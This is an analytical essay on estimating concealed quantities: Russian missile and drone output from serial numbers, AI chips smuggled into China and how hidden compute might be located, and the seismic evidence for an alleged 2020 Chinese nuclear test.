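Long War Journal's *Estimating Russia's Kh-101 Production Capacity* (2022) used marks from 16 downed missiles to estimate how fast Russia was building them. Each missile's 13-digit number includes the design bureau, the version, the quarter and year of manufacture, the batch and the position within the batch. One missile came from batch 24 of the older version in the second quarter of 2018. Another was the first in batch 11 of the newer version, made by 23 November 2022. The older version seems to have ended at batch 34, so Russia had completed at least 20 batches in between. One missile was number 20 in its batch. If every batch had at least 20 missiles, Russia had built at least 402 in 1,698 days, or about seven a month. Some analysts had thought it could build only about three a month.

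The batch size is the weakest part of this estimate, but the tank formula can check it. FDD's *Data From Downed Kh-101 ALCMs* lists six legible positions within a batch: 1, 10, 13, 15, 16 and 20. The formula gives 20 + 20/6 − 1, or about 22 missiles per batch, and a total of about 440. The marks also suggested that production had risen to at least 11 a month in late 2022. Ukrainian officials gave much higher but conflicting figures. The defence minister said Russia had built 120 between February and mid-November, and in December the deputy head of military intelligence said 240.

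Russia then tried to hide the dates. Workers began grinding off the numbers in early 2023, and in August a Kh-101 fell on Kyiv with a number that implied it was made in the eighth quarter of 2018, as Kyiv Post reported. By the following January, analysts at the Ukrainian site Defense Express had worked out that subtracting 5 from the quarter digit gave the true quarter, according to Kyiv Post. Subtracting 5 from the year digit as well gives the third quarter of 2023. The same method works for the missile that hit a Kyiv children's hospital on 8 July 2024. Its digits were 7 and 9, and Conflict Armament Research's *New Kh-101 missile used to strike Kyiv children’s hospital* (2024) dates it to the second quarter of 2024.

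If Russia disguised only the date, analysts can still estimate output from the batch numbers. The missile that Defense Express decoded in January 2024 was number 11 in batch 30, about 390 missiles after the one from November 2022, which implies roughly 30 a month. Ukrainian intelligence said that Russia planned to build about 40 in August 2023. The estimate would be too high if Russia had also started skipping batch numbers, and nobody outside Russia has the records to check.

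Drones have simpler serial numbers. Russia builds a version of the Iranian Shahed-136 at a factory in Alabuga, and most carry a number after the Russian letter Ы. Long War Journal's *Drone Fragment Offers Clue About Russia’s Shahed-136 Production Rate* (2023) reported a drone numbered 421 in October 2023 and concluded that Russia had built at least 420 since July. The true figure was probably much higher. Albright, Anokhin and Faragasso (2024), in *Alabuga’s Production Rate of Shahed 136 Drones*, used launch counts instead of serial numbers to estimate that the factory had made at least 2,300 airframes from April to December 2023.

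Later serial numbers agree better with other evidence. Polonska (2024) reports in *Shahed production in Russia hits 2,000 drones monthly* that a drone from late October 2024 was number 7,069. CNN figures reported by the Kyiv Independent imply that the factory had made about 8,500 by the end of September. Drones with other letters probably account for some of the difference. CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran* lists several such series from Alabuga and a second factory in Izhevsk, so the Ы numbers alone can't give Russia's total output. The numbers reached 11,934 on 21 December 2024 and 30,000 by mid-July 2025, according to Polonska (2025) in *Ukraine downs 30,000th Shahed*. If Russia skipped no numbers, it built about 2,600 drones a month in this series between those dates.

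Production dates are much weaker evidence about stockpiles. In June 2026 the Ukrainian defence adviser Serhii Beskrestnov noted that Shahed-type drones were reaching their targets 5 to 15 days after manufacture, and concluded that Russia had no substantial reserves of them, according to Euromaidan Press' *Production dates on downed Russian weapons* (2026). But Russia chooses which drones to fire, and if it fired the newest first, the wreckage would carry the same dates whether or not it had a reserve. UNITED24 Media's *Russia Has 10,000 Attack Drones Stockpiled* reported that Russia had about 10,000 propeller drones in storage by October, though it may have built up some of that stock after June.

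Iskander ballistic missiles fired in mid-2026 had dates from 2025, and Beskrestnov used these to estimate that Russia had at least 180 to 250 in reserve. Ukrainian military intelligence had estimated nearly 600. His method can't count older missiles that Russia has never fired.

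## Banned AI chips smuggled into China

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and it tightened the rules a year later. Nvidia, which designs most of the world's AI chips, knows roughly how many it has sold, but the number that reached China despite the rules is hidden. Analysts can count Russian missiles from fragments that fall in Ukraine, but foreign investigators cannot enter the Chinese server rooms where smuggled chips end up.

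Chips differ in speed, so analysts usually count them in *H100-equivalents*, named after an Nvidia chip launched in 2023. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, a chip's value is the number of 8-bit calculations it can do per second divided by the H100's 1,979 trillion. Nvidia's newer B200 counts as about 2.5 and the older A100 as about 0.3. The unit doesn't account for memory, which also matters. In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Aqib Zakaria points out that the H20, a chip Nvidia designed to comply with the export rules, counts as only 0.15 but is arguably better than the H100 at running trained models.

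Smugglers usually buy through shell companies in Southeast Asia and may relabel the chips as tea or toys, according to *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a paper for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. In one case, a broker helped a Chinese company order 2,400 H100s through a Malaysian front company. The broker also rented space in a Malaysian data centre to hold the chips before they went on to China, so that Nvidia staff would find them there if they visited.

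The US agency that enforces the rules had only six export control officers for East, South and Southeast Asia, so most of the public evidence comes from journalists and occasional prosecutions. Fortune (2026) describes court records in which one alleged smuggler told another to delete every mention of China from their messages, which prosecutors now have, and said that nobody could use mere talk as evidence against them.

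### Starting from diverted chips

The research group Epoch AI estimated in *Diversion and resale* (2026) that smugglers had brought chips with the computing power of 660,000 Nvidia H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world's AI computing power and a third of China's. Epoch calculated it in two ways, one starting from chips that left the legal supply chain and the other from people who sell chips in China. Every smuggled chip has to leave the legal supply chain and reach a seller in China, so the two results should roughly agree.

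For the first route, Epoch listed the cases of diversion that prosecutors and journalists had alleged in 2024 and 2025. They total about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two cases account for nearly nine-tenths of that. In the larger case, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion of servers, or 141,000 H100-equivalents, to a front company that passed them on to China. In the other, Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found servers containing only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 are mostly B200s and come to 111,000 H100-equivalents.

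Both figures are uncertain. The Supermicro indictment explicitly states only that $510 million of servers reached China, although it also alleges that most of the front company's orders went there. Nobody has publicly shown where Megaspeed's missing chips are. Epoch therefore ran a *Monte Carlo simulation*, which draws a random value for each uncertain number, calculates the total and repeats this many times. It let the value of Supermicro servers that reached China range from $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion, and the number of chips diverted by Megaspeed range from zero to 50,000. It then reduced the total to account for false or exaggerated allegations, assuming about 80% of the reporting was accurate, and divided by the detection rate to account for undetected smuggling.

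Taking the middle of each range gives a rough version of the calculation. Supermicro contributes 106,000 H100-equivalents, Megaspeed 55,000 and the smaller cases 30,000, for a total of 191,000, or 153,000 after the reduction for accuracy. Dividing by a detection rate of 25% gives about 610,000. Epoch's full simulation gave a median of 530,000, with a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

### The detection rate

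The detection rate affects the result more than any other input. As an illustration, suppose that observers knew for certain of 200,000 smuggled H100-equivalents.

| Detection rate | Implied total |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2,000,000 |
| 25% | 800,000 |
| 60% | 333,000 |
| 80% | 250,000 |

This division does not reproduce Epoch's figures, because Epoch also varies the number of known chips, but it shows that errors in the rate change the total most when the rate is low. Lowering the rate from 25% to 10% adds 1.2 million to the total, while raising it from 25% to 80% removes only 550,000. Epoch's main text gives a 90% range of 10% to 80% for the rate, but a footnote gives 10% to 60%. The medians are almost the same, so the discrepancy mainly affects the lowest totals.

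Epoch based its middle value on detection rates for other kinds of concealment, citing 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud. It expects the rate for chips to be higher than for drugs, because catching a repeat smuggler also reveals earlier shipments. This is reasonable, but it relies on analogy. Tax offices can learn about undetected evasion from random audits, while Epoch had no random sample of chip exports.

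The detection rate probably also differs between large and small schemes. If observers had found 60% of the chips in schemes the size of Supermicro's and Megaspeed's but only 10% of those in small ones, the 252,000 chips from the two large cases would imply 420,000, and the 30,000 from the others would imply 300,000. Small schemes would then account for more than two-fifths of all smuggled chips, but only about a tenth of the known ones.

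Detection rates also differ between search methods. C4ADS (2026), a US nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, searched Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data. It found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips between July 2025 and January 2026. It also found 50 diverted shipments from 2023 to 2025, worth about $13.4 million, or about half a percent of the value in the Supermicro case. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the problem. If Epoch's total is anywhere near right, these records cover well under 1% of the chips, so dividing the C4ADS count by 25% would give far too low a total.

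A newly discovered case should change the estimated detection rate as well as the count. Suppose observers know of 141,000 H100-equivalents and think they have found 25% of the total, which gives an estimate of 564,000. An indictment then reveals another 141,000. Dividing the new count by 25% would double the estimate to 1.13 million, although the indictment added no chips to China. The estimate should rise somewhat, because a large discovery is more likely when there is more to discover, but observers have also now found a larger share. Zakaria's estimate for 2025 rose by less, from 240,000 to 312,000, after the Supermicro news.

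### Counting sellers

Epoch's second approach multiplies the number of sellers in China by the average number of chips each one sells, adapting a method that Grunewald and Fist used for 2024. In July 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 sellers offering banned chips online and contacted 25 of them. Some advertisements may be fake, and some sellers don't advertise, so Grunewald and Fist used a range of 38 to 150 sellers. They assumed sales of 17 to 1,000 chips a month per seller, or 204 to 12,000 a year.

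The middle values of those ranges, about 75 sellers with 1,600 chips each, give 120,000 chips in 2024. The lowest values give under 8,000, and the highest give 1.8 million.

The width of the final range depends on how much sellers' sales vary together. The analysts are mainly unsure about the average seller's sales, and having more sellers doesn't reduce that uncertainty. If the average is 500 instead of 1,600, the total falls by more than two-thirds however many sellers there are. If 75 sellers' sales instead varied independently within the range of sales per seller, high and low values would largely cancel, and the total would have a standard error of only about 16%. Epoch chose a compromise that includes one random shock shared by the whole market and separate variation for each seller.

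For 2025, Epoch widened the range for the number of sellers to between 20 and 200, because fewer reports had counted them. It also allowed for much larger sales between April and July, when the US restricted exports of the H20. The Financial Times reported that smugglers sold over $1 billion of chips in those months, almost $400 million of them through a single seller. Epoch assumed that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such sellers, and scaled up its estimate to include buyers who arrange their own imports. It estimated that 700,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled over the two years, with a 90% range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

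Grunewald and Fist also searched three Chinese websites and found 57 advertisements for servers and 75 for single chips. Among sellers who gave a quantity, those offering servers had about 1,200 chips on average and those offering single chips had about 400. If these averages held for all the advertisements, the total stock would be about 98,000 chips. This is only a loose check, because some advertisements were probably fake and the largest sales probably never appeared online.

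### Combining the two routes

Epoch gave the first route more weight because indictments contain specific quantities, then averaged random draws from the two routes. The combined median is 660,000, whereas averaging the two medians with the same weights would have given less than 615,000.

The increase occurs because both ranges extend much further above the middle than below it. Suppose each route gave 300,000, 500,000 or 1 million with equal probability. The median of each is 500,000, but the median of the averages of the nine equally likely pairs is 650,000. The range also narrows, because only one pair in nine averages 1 million.

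That narrowing assumes the routes have independent errors, but they share some of their evidence. Five of the cases appear in both of Epoch's lists, and some of the chips in the Financial Times report may be the same ones as in the Supermicro case. Treating the routes as independent measurements of a single number and weighting each by its precision on a logarithmic scale would instead give about 600,000, with a range of 270,000 to 1.3 million. The choice between these methods matters little because the top of the range is about five times the bottom.

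The second route can also test the guessed detection rate. If 200,000 chips are known and the true total is 700,000, observers have found 29%, which is close to Epoch's 25%. But the second route's range of 230,000 to 2.3 million implies a detection rate from 9% to 87%, which is no narrower than the guessed range.

The overlap between the two lists could help more. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch, releasing it and counting the marked fish in a second catch. The smaller the marked share of the second catch, the larger the estimated population. Epoch's list of diverted chips has 282,000 H100-equivalents, and its list of resold chips has about 53,000. If every resold chip were also on the first list, the estimated total would be 282,000. If only the 9,000 or so chips from cases on both lists overlapped, it would be 1.6 million. The method cannot yet give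 a reliable total because nobody knows how many of the other resold chips came from Supermicro's servers, and the lists, both of which journalists reported on, are not independent samples.

### The CNAS and ChinaTalk estimates

Grunewald and Fist's median estimate for 2024 was about 140,000 smuggled chips. Zakaria added an estimate for 2025 and reached a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 194,000 to 1.3 million. The table gives the medians Epoch compiled for each year.

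| Estimate | Chips | H100-equivalents | 90% range, H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist, 2024 | 136,000 | 103,000 | 13,000–599,000 |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | 169,000 | 159,000 | 64,000–419,000 |
| ChinaTalk, 2025 | 216,000 | 312,000 | 176,000–565,000 |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | 280,000 | 480,000 | 189,000–1,289,000 |

Much of the difference comes from the types of chip. Epoch counts about 23% more chips over the two years than the others combined, but its total in H100-equivalents is 47% higher than Zakaria's because Epoch assumes smugglers moved more of the powerful B200s in 2025. Zakaria also counted all 140,000 chips from 2024 as H100s, while Epoch's conversion allows for the older A100s among them.

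The three estimates agree within their margins of error, but this is weak evidence that they are right. Zakaria took the 2024 figure from CNAS, and Epoch took its ranges for sellers and sales from the same paper. All three rely on many of the same newspaper investigations. Only Epoch's count of diverted chips adds much separate evidence.

In October 2023, Grunewald and Fist had also forecast a 50% chance that smugglers would bring more than 12,500 chips into China in 2024 if there were a concerted effort. Their later nowcast for that year was eleven times that number. The forecast was probably much too low, but the only figure available for scoring it is their own nowcast.

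Their model for 2024 included a second pathway, in which cloud companies in Southeast Asia each order 10,000 to 100,000 chips and divert 40% to 99% of them. They gave this only a 20% chance of being a major pathway that year. The later allegations against Megaspeed describe a similar scheme, with 37% of its imported chips missing. If those chips went to China, a model built mainly on small sellers would have left out one of the largest sources.

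### Two counts of all Chinese computing power

Zakaria's smuggling figure was part of a count of all the AI computing power available to China, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The table gives the count in H100-equivalents.

| Source | Median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
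| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| **Total** | **2.8 million** | **1.8–4.8 million** |

Zakaria's colleague Nick Corvino started from demand instead, in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*. Corvino estimated that running AI models for Chinese users and companies takes the equivalent of 237,000 H100s running around the clock. Chips that serve users are busy only about 55% of the time, so the actual number needed is about 431,000. Training new models takes another 128,000, for a minimum of about 558,000. Corvino then assumed that only 20% of the chips China has acquired are in use at any moment, because others are in transit, in reserve or not yet installed. Dividing 558,000 by 20% gives 2.8 million, the same as Zakaria's total.

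The two did not share their numbers until both had finished, so neither could deliberately adjust a result to match. But Corvino's result depends heavily on the 20% figure. Using 10% instead gives 5.6 million, and using 30% gives 1.9 million. If the method were equally likely to land anywhere in that range on a logarithmic scale, it would come within 10% of Zakaria's figure by luck about one time in five.

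The last step also seems to count idle chips twice. Corvino defines the 20% as the share of all chips in use at a given moment, but the 558,000 already includes chips that are idle at that moment. The chips in use are the 237,000 that serve users plus a yearly average of about 34,000 for training. Dividing those 271,000 by 20% gives 1.4 million, half of Corvino's answer. The agreement may therefore come from two errors that cancel out, a possibility Corvino acknowledges.

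Even if both totals are right, they are weak evidence about how many chips were smuggled. Zakaria's total would be 2.4 million with no smuggled chips and 3.7 million at the top of the smuggling range, and both figures lie well inside Corvino's range of 1.9 to 5.6 million.

Official Chinese figures don't settle the matter either. One ChinaTalk reader calculated that the government's claim of 140 trillion tokens a day (the word fragments AI models process) would require 7.3 million H100-equivalents. Another cited a government speech that put China's AI computing power at 1.59 × 10²¹ calculations per second at the end of 2025. That is about 0.8 million H100-equivalents if the figure refers to 8-bit calculations, or 1.6 million if it refers to 16-bit ones. Zakaria's figure for chips inside China, excluding rented ones, is 1.8 million.

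### Where hidden chips could be

Finding out who owns a chip is easier than finding the building it is in. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips (78%) to the companies that own them. The buildings in Epoch's separate catalogue hold only 15% of the chips, but Epoch deliberately looked only for the largest data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the remaining 4.5 million chips to their owners, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

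Satellites can find a large data centre by its cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents uses about 10 megawatts of power and needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which are unusual for a building of its size. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100-equivalents fit in a shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably find sites above 10 megawatts but may miss smaller ones.

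This threshold is based on a single study, in which an image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. Four is a small enough sample that a classifier that finds half of all such small sites would still miss all four about 6% of the time. The largest of the four used 3.2 megawatts, so the study provides little evidence about sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten also say that even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents might escape notice if someone is deliberately hiding it.

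Electricity records could help find hidden data centres, but many ordinary buildings use as much power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) cites an estimate of about 500 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, and points out that a project could spread its chips among existing ones. It therefore recommends tracking chips from the factory onwards instead of searching for buildings. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) suggests combining satellite images with inspections and records from suppliers of other data centre equipment. It says even these methods would probably struggle with underwater or otherwise well-hidden sites.

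Smuggled chips may not need hidden buildings, because selling banned chips is legal inside China and owners can put them in ordinary data centres. Epoch's 660,000 H100-equivalents would fill 66 sites of 10,000 each. The Decoder describes a Bloomberg investigation that found plans for 39 data centres in Xinjiang and Qinghai, which together would use more than 115,000 banned Nvidia chips. The plans did not explain where the chips would come from, and they do not prove that anyone has them. Satellite images could show these buildings but not which chips were inside.

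The same problem would arise if governments agreed to limit AI development and one of them cheated. *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, describes how the United States and China could reach such an agreement, as a recommendation rather than a prediction. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the group estimates that the two countries could locate 98.5% of existing chips, mainly through sales records and because the biggest data centres are hard to hide, leaving up to about 1.5% for a secret project. If China began diverting chips a year before the agreement and did it competently, the group's 80% range for the amount it could divert is 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI computing power.

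These figures concern a hypothetical agreement, so they are not estimates of any secret project today. They also assume more cooperation than investigators now have, since both governments would open sales records and let inspectors into data centres. Epoch estimates that smuggled chips make up about 3% of the world total, and Koopmanschap and Barten's million unaccounted-for chips are about 5%. To reach 1.5%, inspectors would have to trace most of the chips that public researchers cannot.

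## The suspected Chinese nuclear test of 22 June 2020

The question here is whether China conducted a nuclear test on the afternoon of 22 June 2020, whereas analysts of chip smuggling are trying to estimate an amount. The main public evidence is a weak tremor recorded by a station in Kazakhstan.

China's last declared nuclear test was in 1996, the year it signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions. On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the US undersecretary of state for arms control, told a disarmament conference in Geneva that China had secretly tested a nuclear device on 22 June 2020. He said China had hidden the explosion by *decoupling*, which means firing the device in a large underground cavity to muffle the shock. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) reports that this was the first time the United States had directly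 accused China of breaking its obligations under the treaty. China called the accusation groundless and said the United States wanted a pretext to resume its own tests.

The treaty is not yet in force, but the organisation set up to enforce it, the CTBTO, already runs a worldwide network of monitoring stations. The CTBTO's head, Robert Floyd, replied the same day. According to the CTBTO (2026), the network can detect nuclear explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3% of the Hiroshima bomb's yield, and it detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test on 22 June 2020.

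On 17 February Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said that a station in Kazakhstan had measured a magnitude 2.75 explosion at Lop Nur, China's test site, about 720 km away (Al Arabiya, *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test*, 2026). He saw very little chance that it was anything but a single explosion. Floyd then said in another statement that the CTBTO's network had detected two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart, at 09:18 UTC on 22 June 2020 (CTBTO, 2026). Both were far below the 500-tonne level, so the data could not show what had caused them.

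Osugi (2026), in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, finds it unclear why Floyd's account changed, but the two statements are compatible, because the network can recognise nuclear tests only from 500 tonnes upwards yet records many events too small to recognise.

### Telling an explosion from an earthquake

An underground explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, so it mainly produces compressional waves, which squeeze and stretch the ground along their path. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other, producing stronger shear waves, which shake the ground from side to side. Seismologists therefore treat a high ratio of compressional to shear wave strength as evidence of an explosion.

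Seismologists can also compare a new event with earlier ones from the same area. A magnitude 4.8 event occurred near Lop Nur on 27 February 2022. *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor Earthquake* (Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk, 2022) found that its waves looked more like those of earlier earthquakes in the region than those of China's past nuclear tests.

That event was much easier to classify than the one in 2020. Waves grow tenfold with each unit of magnitude, so those from a magnitude 4.8 event are roughly 100 times as large as those from one of 2.75. *Exploration of Machine Learning Methods to Seismic Event Discrimination* (2025) reports that seismologists in the US Pacific Northwest have had trouble telling earthquakes below magnitude 3 from mining blasts and single explosions, even at stations within 150 km.

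Relying on one station makes the problem worse because an earthquake sends out shear waves unevenly. A station in some directions may receive few of them and record something that resembles an explosion. Stations on several sides would reveal the difference. NORSAR, a Norwegian institute that watches for nuclear tests, found the 2020 signal and reported strong compressional waves relative to shear waves, which fits an explosion. But it warned that earthquakes can look similar when only one good station has recorded them, and said it could neither confirm nor refute the allegation.

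A third kind of evidence is the 12-second gap between the two events. An explosion can leave a cavity that later collapses and causes another tremor. *Distinguishing the aftershock sequences of the DPRK5 and DPRK6 underground nuclear tests* (2021) reports that a magnitude 4.11 event, probably such a collapse, came eight and a half minutes after North Korea's 2017 test. Rombach (2026), in *China’s Secret Nuclear Tests*, a paper for a German research institute, treats the later of the two Chinese events as a collapse and says the pair resembles neither natural earthquakes nor typical mining blasts. NORSAR's finding contradicts the claim about earthquakes. Stone's *Allegations of a Chinese nuclear blast may reignite weapons testing* (2026), an article in Science, gives a pair of small earthquakes as the simpler explanation, since such pairs are common.

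The published locations don't fit a collapse either. The CTBTO's coordinates for the two events are about 59 km apart, too far for one to be the collapse of a cavity made by the other. Coordinates from one station could easily be wrong by that much, but that also makes them poor evidence that the events happened at the test site, which Osugi notes is more than 100 km from both points. A collapse is also hard to reconcile with strong muffling, which works best when the blast leaves the cavity walls intact.

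Even if the event was certainly an explosion, it might not have been nuclear. Mines blast rock, and weapons laboratories set off chemical explosives at test sites for legitimate research. In October 2023, American scientists detonated 16.3 tonnes of chemical explosives in a chamber at the Nevada test site, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. Christopher Wright, a nuclear analyst whom Stone quotes, thinks a chemical explosion of "only a few to several tons" could have produced the Chinese signal.

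### Searching old records for small events

The usual detector in a monitoring network compares the average shaking over the last few seconds with the average over a longer period, and flags a signal when the ratio passes a threshold. It doesn't use the signal's shape, so it misses signals that barely rise above the background.

A more sensitive method uses past events as templates. Waves from two sources in nearly the same place travel through the same rock, so they arrive with nearly the same pattern. A computer slides the old recording along the new one and looks for a match. Kitov (2026) reports in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* that this method can find a signal only a tenth as strong as the noise when the noise is artificial and random. Detection is harder in real noise, which contains other weak events that resemble the template. Liang cites two experts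 at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory who wrote in 2020 that records of past tests might let the network detect new explosions at known sites down to a few tonnes or less.

Kitov used the method to search the network's data for 21 to 23 June 2020 over a large area of western China that includes Lop Nur. The network's routine catalogue lists only one event there on those days, of magnitude 3.87, at 10:38 UTC on 22 June. Kitov judged it too strong to mistake for a hidden test. It seems to be the event that the US Geological Survey recorded at magnitude 4.1, about 200 km from the test site. The template search found 30 events. Twenty were between 06:00 and 15:00 UTC, which is mostly daytime in western China, so Kitov suspects mining and other industry.

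Kitov doesn't say whether any of the 30 is the 09:18 signal, and the search was not well suited to finding a test. Its 76 templates came from events since 2003, so none came from a nuclear test. A template works only for sources close to the original event, within several kilometres for nearby stations and tens of kilometres for distant ones. Together the templates covered about 4% of the area if each reached 10 km, and at most about 37% if each reached 30 km. The search could easily have missed a test in a part of Lop Nur with no recent earthquakes or blasts.

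### How large the explosion could have been

The size of the waves gives a rough yield. For hard rock in this part of Asia, seismologists often use a formula that they fitted to Soviet tests in Kazakhstan:

magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀(yield in thousands of tonnes).

For a magnitude of 2.75, the logarithm is (2.75 − 4.45)/0.75, or −2.27, so the yield is 0.0054 thousand tonnes, or 5.4 tonnes. An error of 0.3 in the magnitude would change the yield to about 2 or 14 tonnes. The formula comes from much larger tests, so it may not hold at this size. Osugi reports NORSAR's range as 3 to 15 tonnes, and Rombach gives a State Department estimate of 10 tonnes. The same formula puts an explosion of 500 tonnes at magnitude 4.2, which fits Kitov's finding that the network's catalogue for the region is complete only above about magnitude 4.

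These figures assume that the explosive was packed against the rock. In a large cavity, the gas from the explosion expands and loses pressure before it reaches the walls, so the rock moves much less and the explosion looks smaller from a distance. The greatest recorded reduction in apparent yield was a factor of 70, in a cavity inside a salt dome. According to Liang's summary of a 2012 report, the US National Academies of Sciences expected a factor of only 20 to 40 in harder rock. Kitov gives 5 to 10 for long chambers similar to tunnels. The table shows each estimate of the apparent yield multiplied by these factors.

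| Apparent yield, in tonnes | Tunnel (5 to 10) | Cavity in hard rock (20 to 40) | Cavity in salt (70) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (NORSAR, low) | 15–30 | 60–120 | 210 |
| 5.4 (formula) | 27–54 | 108–216 | 378 |
| 10 (State Department) | 50–100 | 200–400 | 700 |
| 15 (NORSAR, high) | 75–150 | 300–600 | 1,050 |

A true yield of hundreds of tonnes is therefore possible, but it would require a large purpose-built cavity. In hard rock, it would also require muffling near the top of the range, unless the signal was stronger than the formula suggests. Liang says China conducted its past tests at Lop Nur in granite or other rock. Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, a study for the think tank CSIS, point out that Lop Nur is also a salt lake, which would suit decoupling.

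DiNanno said China was preparing tests with yields of hundreds of tonnes, but US officials have not claimed that the 2020 test was that large, and Yeaw declined to give its yield. The yield affects what China could have learned from the test. According to the National Academies report, tests under 100 tonnes are useful for checking safety and developing simple low-yield weapons, while those between 100 and 1,000 tonnes can help improve more advanced designs.

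The CTBTO's 500-tonne threshold applies to unmuffled explosions. If muffling reduced the signal by a factor of 20 to 40, a device would need a yield of 10,000 to 20,000 tonnes to produce the same signal as an unmuffled 500-tonne explosion. Floyd's first statement is therefore strong evidence against a large test packed against the rock, but almost no evidence against a muffled test of a few hundred tonnes, which the CTBTO would not have recognised.

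Muffling an explosion is hard, however. Kitov says that hiding one of about 1,000 tonnes would require a cavity with a radius of roughly 20 metres. If the volume needed is proportional to the yield, a 300-tonne explosion would need a radius of about 13 metres. Digging that cavity would mean removing about 10,000 cubic metres of granite, weighing about 27,000 tonnes. In hard rock, radioactive material may also leak to the surface through cracks. No government has published a detection of such material from June 2020.

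Rombach assumes the explosion was muffled, multiplies 10 tonnes by 20 to 40, and argues that the resulting 200 to 400 tonnes strongly suggests a nuclear explosion, since permitted experiments with chemical explosives are smaller. This is circular, because the muffling is part of what the argument is supposed to establish. Without that assumption, the signal shows at most an explosion that looked like a few tonnes.

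### Why the judgments differ

| Who | Evidence | Judgment |
|---|---|---|
| US State Department | The signal in Kazakhstan, and perhaps secret intelligence | A single explosion, and a nuclear one |
| CTBTO | Its own monitoring network | Two very small events of unknown cause |
| NORSAR | The signal in Kazakhstan | The waves fit an explosion, but an earthquake is possible |
| Rodgers and Bermudez | Two satellite images and public earthquake catalogues | No sign of a test, but inconclusive |

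Some of these judgments hardly conflict. Rodgers and Bermudez compared images of the northern tunnel area from 26 March and 25 June 2020 and saw no significant change. But Lop Nur is large, and a test there could have left no visible mark. Workers would also probably have dug any cavity before March, so images from 2018 and 2019 would be a better place to look for excavated rock. Rodgers and Bermudez found no events at the site in the catalogues they searched, but most catalogues don't reliably record tremors as small as magnitude 2.75 in such a remote region. Before Yeaw gave the time and magnitude, Michigan Public (2026) reported that the arms control researcher Jeffrey Lewis had also found no sign of an explosion in public seismic data. These searches were weak, so their failure to find a test is only slight evidence against one.

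The State Department and NORSAR looked at the same kind of signal but disagree about what it shows. Yeaw thinks it almost rules out an earthquake. Ben Dando, NORSAR's head of seismology and verification, said in *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (Brumfiel, 2026) that the signal was weak, that only one station had recorded it and that an earthquake was still possible. In terms of Bayes' rule, they disagree about the likelihood ratio, or how much more likely an explosion is to produce such a signal than an earthquake is. More recordings of the event could settle that.

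Even if the event was an explosion, the seismic waves may not show whether it was nuclear, because a small chemical blast and a muffled nuclear test can look the same. An analyst's answer then depends mostly on the prior. Suppose that 90% of explosions and 15% of small earthquakes would produce a signal like this one. The table shows the results for two imaginary analysts who agree on those figures but start from different priors.

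| Explanation | Suspicious analyst, before | After | Sceptical analyst, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear test | 50% | 75% | 5% | 10% |
| Chemical explosion | 10% | 15% | 35% | 70% |
| Earthquake | 40% | 10% | 60% | 20% |

Both now think an explosion is likely (90% and 80%), but they disagree more than before about whether China tested a nuclear device. If earthquakes instead produce such a signal 45% of the time, as NORSAR's caution might suggest, the sceptic's probability of any explosion falls from 80% to 57%, but the probability of a nuclear test falls only from 10% to 7%.

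Several facts support a high prior that China conducted a test. In 2019 the State Department said that China had "probably carried out multiple nuclear weapon-related tests or experiments in 2018". In April 2020, two months before the alleged test, the United States was worried about the pace of activity and digging at Lop Nur, according to The Strategist's *Revelations of Chinese nuclear tests mark start of a new era*. China has conducted only 45 declared tests, against more than 1,000 by the United States, and is expanding its arsenal quickly, so it would learn more from each new test. The State Department also noted in its 2020 report that China had blocked the CTBTO's access to seismic sensors in China, according to PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026).

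Much of this evidence also fits a legal programme. The treaty permits subcritical experiments, in which scientists use explosives to compress nuclear material without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. Such experiments also need tunnels. When satellites showed a new tunnel at Lop Nur in 2021, Lewis told Michigan Public (2021) that it was probably for subcritical tests. In 2020 the State Department listed most of its findings on Chinese testing as concerns on which it could not reach a firm conclusion, according to CSIS's *Decoding the Latest U.S. Report on Arms Control*.

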